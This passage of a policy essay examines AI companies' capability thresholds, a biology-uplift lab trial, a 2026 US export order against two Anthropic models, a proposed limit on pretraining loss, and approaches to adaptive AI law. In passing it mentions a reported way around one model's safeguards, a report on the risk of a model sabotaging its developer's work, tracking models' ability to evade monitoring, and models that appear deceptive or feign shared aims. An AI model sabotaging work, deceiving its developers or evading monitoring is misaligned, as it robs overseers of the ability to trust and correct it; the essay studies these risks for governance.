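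The companies also have to predict whether their safeguards will be ready when a model needs them, which is a forecast of their own compliance. Anthropic's first policy included a promise to pause development if the safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but the original promise put pressure on the company to finish its safeguards in time, and the new safety goals are explicitly "not hard commitments".

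When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it had not yet specified its safeguards for models at the Critical level, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It needed them sixteen months later, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days.

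These policies are at least easy to correct. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, and in one of them it rewrote the higher biology threshold to fit the threat better. But a company can loosen an inconvenient threshold just as quickly. Anthropic also acknowledges in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough.

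### Biology, May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger safeguards switched on for the first time. The company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the lower biology threshold, though it had not concluded that it had. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed a release only if the model's abilities were far enough below the threshold or the stronger safeguards were in place, so uncertainty was enough to trigger them. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definite evidence that it was.

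Part of Anthropic's evidence came from a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, and those with only the internet averaged 25 percent. However, someone with a good written plan could still fail to make a working weapon, because laboratory work depends on practical skills that are hard to learn from text.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI help carried over to a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The first group, of 76, could use the internet but no AI. The second, of 77, could also use the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety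 filters turned off. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

The participants had five tasks, which used a harmless virus and together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to choose. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

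Before the trial, its designers had assumed certain success rates in order to decide how many people to recruit. A separate survey had asked biology experts and skilled forecasters for their predictions. Both were far too high:

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
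| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, about nine or ten people in the AI group would have finished instead of five. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

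Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the step. Combining all the tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 times. They planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

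The models were weakest at the DNA task, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and beginners could not spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### Was the precaution a mistake?

The trial is a reasonable test of Anthropic's lower threshold, because the participants had roughly the background it describes. The models of mid-2025 probably gave such people modest help at most. It is impossible to say whether modest help is "significant" under the policy, since the policy gives no number. Participants received a working laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or connect the steps into one project. A real attacker would face those obstacles, but AI might also help with them, and the trial did not measure that help.

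Anthropic's fear was therefore probably premature for Claude Opus 4, at least for beginners working alone. Its decision still looks reasonable, because the trial began five weeks after the model came out and its results came almost nine months after the release. By then Anthropic had released more capable models, and the results could not show how much those would help. A company that waited for this kind of evidence would be setting safeguards for models it had already replaced.

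The burden was also fairly small. In early 2025 Anthropic's researchers had tested a version of the filters that refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and added about 24 percent to the computing needed for each answer. The filters must also have refused some biologists doing legitimate work, although the policy allows exemptions for trusted users. An attack would have been irreversible, but the company could have removed the filters within days if later evidence had been reassuring.

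That argument works for safeguards that impose little burden, but would be much weaker for a rule that stopped a company from releasing the model. It also provides no criterion for relaxing a safeguard. Proving that a capable model cannot help with something is very hard, so if doubt alone triggers a safeguard, better models will seldom be exempt.

### The judgements of 2026

Anthropic's later decisions have depended more on judgement. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling out that level of capability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, a precaution it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus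 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, thought the release was right but that the process behind it was breaking down.

In biology, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold in September 2026. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement as well, but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

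Test results may understate what a model can do, sometimes greatly, partly because testers limit the computing it may use. When AISI raised its limit twentyfold, its estimate of the longest cybersecurity tasks the best models could reliably finish rose from about two hours of skilled human work to 14. The newest models gained most from the extra computing, so a fixed limit can make progress look slower than it is. The biology trial suggests that tests can also overstate a model's practical ability, since models that beat experts on written biology tests gave beginners little help in a laboratory. A company setting a capability threshold has to allow for both errors.

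### The export order of June 2026

Governments can also act on a judgement about capability without publishing a threshold, as the United States did in June 2026. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos 5 model with safeguards that kept ordinary users from accessing Mythos's hacking abilities. On June 12, the Commerce Department informed the company by letter that it now needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff.

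The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic said that it could not separate them from Americans at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One was the department's power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was its power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

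According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, but officials told the company they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic believed the method gave access to Mythos's abilities in only one specific case and would also work on other companies' public models, which the government had not restricted. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts".

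The government had some basis for concern. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, so it could hardly argue that the abilities were harmless. Mayer Brown also considers the risk from foreign intelligence services to be supported by the public record. But outsiders could not judge whether the method made Fable 5 more dangerous than its competitors, and only greater danger would have justified singling it out. Anthropic and the government were already on bad terms. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and some observers suspected that the order was a punishment.

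The legal basis was also doubtful. For years the department had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export as long as the software stayed where it was. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked it. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

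On June 26 the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30, after 18 days of restrictions, it withdrew the order altogether, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) records.

By that measure the order was easier to correct than the old limits on computer exports, one of which stayed unchanged for three and a half years, because a letter needs no vote, public consultation or report to Congress. But exporters in the 1990s could calculate a computer's rating to find out whether they needed a licence. In 2026 no developer could tell which ability, at what level, would prompt another letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government never published the order and urges it to explain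 the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models might be affected.

The uncertainty may have influenced other companies. On the same day as the partial exemption, another developer announced that it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Mayer Brown suggests that officials could publish a control with technical parameters once they had identified those parameters. They would have to define a capability threshold and a test for it, which AI companies have found difficult even with far more access to the models.

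### A speed limit based on prediction

In late 2026 the companies began to discuss limiting how fast models improve, instead of waiting for each one to reach a dangerous level. On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that developers share a measure called pretraining loss and use it to help set common safety standards. They would agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

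Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Suppose the text has n tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. The loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in three, the loss falls to 1.10 and the perplexity to 3. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

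Loss has a clear advantage over training compute as a basis for limits because it also reflects improvements in pretraining methods. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5, although they help competitors gauge the company's progress.

Those figures also show the measure's weakness. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed the whole development of reasoning models. Loss has fallen quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the same limit would affect today's developers much more.

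Kaplan replied on December 4. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but gave three reasons not to rely on loss alone. His first was that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison he used, which combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

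| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly identical losses.

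Kaplan next objected that developers could game the measure by changing their training in ways that raise the loss without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give some tokens in ordinary text a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's loss would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would notice that trick at once but might miss a subtler one. Some honest changes in training methods also raise the loss.

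His last objection was that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, the limit could make models more dangerous even if every company obeyed it.

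Pachocki had already acknowledged that his measure leaves out advances made after pretraining and that losses are hard to compare between companies. Each company calculates loss on its own text and in its own units, so for now outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make the losses comparable fairly easily by testing every model on the same text.

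Larsen and colleagues are more worried about what happens when a limit ends. Developers would keep discovering better training methods while it lasted, and could then use them all at once. A thief or a company that broke the agreement could use them sooner. They still favour the proposal, because a delay gives safety researchers more time even if some of the lost progress returns quickly. But they doubt it would be enough, because reinforcement learning may already be able to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build more capable systems without breaking the limit.

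Kaplan wants developers to track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. This would catch o3, but it has the same difficulties as capability testing, since a score can understate what a model can do and AI's effect on the pace of research is hard to separate from that of other factors. Loss is still useful as a cross-check, because auditors could see from a sharp fall that a new model may be much stronger than its predecessors before anyone has worked out how to test it.

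None of this is binding yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that after training a model that advances the frontier, developers wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about AI that improves itself.

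## Should lawmakers wait for evidence, act on forecasts, or write rules that take effect later?

Capability thresholds and the proposed limits on pretraining loss would both tie an AI company's duties to measurements it has not yet made. Lawmakers could write statutes the same way, wait until a technology causes harm, or restrict it now because they expect it to become dangerous. Defenders of these three approaches disagree mainly about how good forecasts are, how well courts cope with new technology, and how quickly governments can learn.

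### Waiting for harm

Dickinson starts from the premise that lawmakers cannot know everything they need to write good rules. For self-driving cars, they would have to understand the sensors and software, how people in each town drive, and how much risk each person would accept for more convenience. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that knowledge like these local driving habits and personal preferences is spread among millions of people, and no central authority can collect it. Some of it doesn't exist until people face the choice, so more data or better AI would not solve the problem.

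Dickinson's next premise is that early mistakes last and benefit large companies. Agencies are slow to change a rule because they must prepare long analyses and expect to defend every revision in court. Big firms have the staff to influence the drafting and the money to comply. Dickinson's main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to stop hackers. A 1996 amendment extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. The Act also prohibited "exceeding authorized access", which could be read to make it a crime for an employee to check private email at work. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021.

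Dickinson also argues that general law can substitute for new statutes. In 1983 a Georgia court held a telephone company liable for libel after its directory printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The law did not require anyone to have chosen the offending words, so it can also cover false statements by a chatbot. Courts can also handle cases about machines nobody fully understands. When Toyota cars accelerated by themselves, a federal judge let the litigation go ahead even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the software bug.

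In the Cato Institute podcast *AI Must We Act Now*, the economist John Cochrane puts the burden of proof on the regulator. He says that anyone proposing a rule should first identify a market failure, then show that the rule would fix it, and consider how the regulator might fail. He would deal with problems as they appear, as governments did with aircraft.

This position is weakest on disasters much larger than an early aircraft crash, which killed a few people and left a wreck that engineers could study before the next flight. A company can't pay damages that exceed what it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does less to prevent the worst harms. The market failure is also easy to identify, because most of the victims of such a disaster would never have bought the product.

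Dickinson and Frazier reply that slow courts are better than lasting mistakes, but they accept narrow, temporary statutes for new risks that threaten whole systems. That is a large concession, since catastrophic risk is the main reason people have proposed special laws for frontier AI. Waiting doesn't guarantee a good rule either. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, counts the steamboat acts of 1838, 1852 and 1871 among regulations that failed to prevent harm, although exploding boilers were a familiar danger by then.

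### Acting on a forecast

People who want early rules draw the opposite lesson from Collingridge's dilemma. They argue that if a technology gets harder to control as it spreads, lawmakers should act while they still can control it. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three researchers what California should do instead. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the historical case for early rules.

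Supporters of acting on forecasts argue that evidence includes sound prediction as well as observed harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. They also argue that early design choices are hard to undo, that the chance to influence them does not last, and that companies may hide what they know. They cite the British government's Stern Review of climate change, which estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1 percent of world output a year and that failing to act would cost 5 to 20 percent.

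Three histories support these premises:

- Researchers had warned about computer security since the 1970s. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, disabled or slowed many of the machines it reached, and it infected 5 to 10 percent of all computers on the internet within a day. The weaknesses remained when the network became a commercial one.
- Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s. Tobacco companies' own research agreed, but they spent decades casting doubt on it. The main settlement with American states came in 1998.
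- Oil companies' scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately from the 1970s, while the companies told the public that the science was uncertain.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group, objected to the first of these histories when the report was still a draft. It said that in 1975 there was no internet protocol to secure, there were no personal computers, and nobody intended the research network to become a worldwide public medium. It argued that regulators would have guessed wrong about most of the later problems, and that established telephone companies would have used the rules to protect their revenue. The group thinks governments can anticipate a technology's effects by three or four years at most.

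The critics are right about the dates. A narrower version of the claim holds, because after the worm of 1988 governments had a few years to demand better security before large numbers of people came online. But they would then have been responding to a demonstrated harm. Smokers were already dying, so the tobacco history is not about forecasting either. It is better evidence against relying on courts, which took more than 40 years to produce a settlement. Only the climate history involves a prediction of future harm, and that prediction came from well-understood physics. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of what the next AI model will be able to do.

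Some commenters on the draft also objected that AI companies already publish safety reports, which tobacco companies never did. Bommasani and colleagues answer that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives, and that only time will show whether the companies keep their promises. Their proposals are milder than the history they cite suggests. They recommend disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents, all of which would help a government learn whether it needs to do more.

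### Preparing to act

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, turn that kind of proposal into a strategy. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend the time building up what governments know and are able to do. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

1. AI may cause a change as great as the industrial revolution within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to handle it.
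3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
4. The institutions to provide it will take years to build.

Forecasts about technology can be wrong in either direction. The personal computer made the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping, mostly obsolete almost immediately. The International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off while the industry grew by about 25 percent a year. Lawmakers who distrust forecasts of danger therefore have no reason to trust forecasts of little change.

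Winter and Bullock want AI companies to report test results and security measures to the government, and to publish whatever isn't sensitive. Auditors would check the reports. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They argue that because the burden on companies is so small, governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, even if there is a 95 percent chance that the money is wasted.

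That last step is too broad, because if a small chance of affecting the most important invention in history justifies any expense, it could also justify severe restrictions. Winter and Bullock avoid this conclusion by treating lost innovation as a different kind of drawback, because they expect new technology to do more good than harm. Their case for cheap reporting requirements doesn't depend on that expectation.

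Sceptics of regulation can also object that reports are useless if nobody reads them. Dickinson and Frazier point to American environmental impact statements, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each, although federal auditors found little information on their costs and benefits. Winter and Bullock would answer that this is why governments should hire and train people first. Officials might also misuse their new powers. The export order that shut down two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 lends some support to both sides. Officials used a broad power without publishing any criteria, and better information might have let them act more narrowly.

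Preparation leads to a rule only if someone decides when to act, and a company can make that decision in advance with an if-then commitment. In the version Karnofsky (2024) describes, the company promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay deployment if those protections are missing. Several AI companies have made such promises. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, objects that they do not cover every company, carry no penalties and let private firms decide how much safety is enough. Skladany proposes that legislatures pass the conditions and consequences now, with most of the duties taking effect only if the conditions occur.

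### A worked illustration

Some invented numbers make the disagreement easier to see. Suppose a harm of 100 will arrive with probability p. An early rule costs 10 whether or not the harm comes, and prevents 60 of it. A late rule costs 10 only if the harm comes, but prevents just 30. The expected losses are

early rule: 10 + 40p

late rule: 80p

The early rule is better when p is above 1/4.

Now suppose that monitoring costs 2 and gives lawmakers an 80 percent chance of acting in time, with no false alarms. If the harm is on its way and they act in time, they lose 50: the rule costs 10, and 40 of the harm remains. If they miss it, they fall back on the late rule and lose 80. The average is 56, so the expected loss is

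monitoring: 2 + 56p

Monitoring beats the late rule when p is above 1/12 and beats the early rule when p is below 1/2. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and someone who puts it at 45 percent should therefore both choose monitoring. Such agreement is useful for AI, where Bommasani and colleagues report that some experts expect large-scale harm within months and others think it is decades away.

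The range depends heavily on the assumptions. If the harm is irreversible, a late rule prevents none of it, so lawmakers who miss the warning lose the full 100. Monitoring may also be less reliable than they hoped.

| Assumptions | Waiting is best | Monitoring is best | Acting early is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | p below 8% | 8% to 50% | above 50% |
| Irreversible harm | below 5% | 5% to 40% | above 40% |
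| Monitoring gives a 40% chance of acting in time | below 17% | 17% to 29% | above 29% |
| Both changes | below 10% | 10% to 20% | above 20% |

Under the original assumptions, monitoring is never the best choice if it gives less than about a 27 percent chance of acting in time. If false alarms trigger the rule in a fifth of the cases where no harm is coming, the range in which monitoring is the best choice shrinks to between 15 and 43 percent.

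Dickinson would dispute the assumption that an early rule prevents 60. Suppose a rule based on a forecast is poorly targeted and prevents only 40, while lawmakers who monitor the technology first still prevent 60. The early rule then does worse than monitoring at every probability.

### Clauses that let a rule change

Legislators who want a rule to adapt can add a sunset clause, which requires the rule's supporters to make the case for renewing it. The clause fails if the legislature renews the rule out of habit or lets a useful rule lapse during a political deadlock. Dickinson and Frazier also recommend sunrise clauses, which delay a rule until, for example, the agency has staff who can understand the reports it will receive. Opponents can then keep the rule from taking effect by refusing to fund the staff.

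Scheduled reviews keep the rule in force while someone studies how it is working. Dickinson and Frazier say the statute should name the reviewer, the measures of success and the findings that would lead to a change. They give no figures on how often such reviews take place or alter a rule. The few known cases are not enough to estimate this, but they show several ways a review can fail. Germany's review of automated driving came due before there were cars to study. In Illinois, the deadline for appointing the biometrics committee passed before the Act that created it took effect. The Bush administration barely attempted the military assessment required for exports of faster computers.

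California's reviews of its electric car mandate changed the rule. The battery experts were asked a specific question, and the board that received their findings could cancel the early quotas. The state's coming review of its frontier AI law has a less promising design, because the department conducting it can only advise.

Delegation lets officials change a number without a new statute, but a small drafting choice can defeat that purpose, as it did in SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. From 2027 an agency could have changed the first figure but not the second. Since a model had to meet both conditions, the agency could have exempted more models but could not have covered any that cost less than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks* cites a projection that the cost of a 10^26 training run would fall from about $155 million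 in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, it would have dropped below $100 million after about 16 months, before the agency could change the operations threshold.

Winter and Bullock think legislators added the rigid figure to assure start-ups that the law would reach only very large companies. A power to adjust the number would have weakened that assurance and given unelected officials more control over an important industry. Officials may also leave such a power unused, as the European Commission apparently has with the AI Act's compute threshold. If they do use it, they may be able to change only the number, even when the problem is what the law measures. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend letting officials replace the metric as well.

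An indexed threshold, such as a tenth of the largest training run so far, adjusts automatically. This makes sense if the aim is to keep a lead over rivals, as it partly was with controls on computer exports, but not if the aim is to catch every model with a given dangerous ability. Indexing also does poorly on one of Bommasani and colleagues' practical tests, whether outsiders can check that a rule applies, because they would need several companies' training figures, which are mostly secret.

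With a contingent trigger, lawmakers don't have to set a date or a moving number, but someone has to decide whether the condition has been met. Skladany suggests laws that would raise unemployment benefits or taxes on the rich if AI led to job losses. In the Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane cites an American unemployment rate of 4.1 percent, while his interviewer mentions an apparent fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. A trigger based on general unemployment would not have been met, but one based on young workers in those jobs might have been, whether or not AI caused the fall.

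Vague triggers can lead to a different dispute, over whether they have been met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions someone might have set in 2020 for pausing AI development, such as a model that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. It argues that companies should pause because AI has now met or nearly met all of them. A developer could answer that the behaviour appeared mostly in artificial tests and did no damage. The phrase "deceptive behaviour" alone would not settle the argument, so legislators would have to specify the test, who runs it and what score triggers the rule.

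Even a precise trigger may come too late. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would have countries agree to act once AI systems reach certain dangerous capabilities. A critic asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink" and hope to stop there. Drafters can leave more time by choosing an earlier warning sign, but they then need to forecast how soon the danger will follow.
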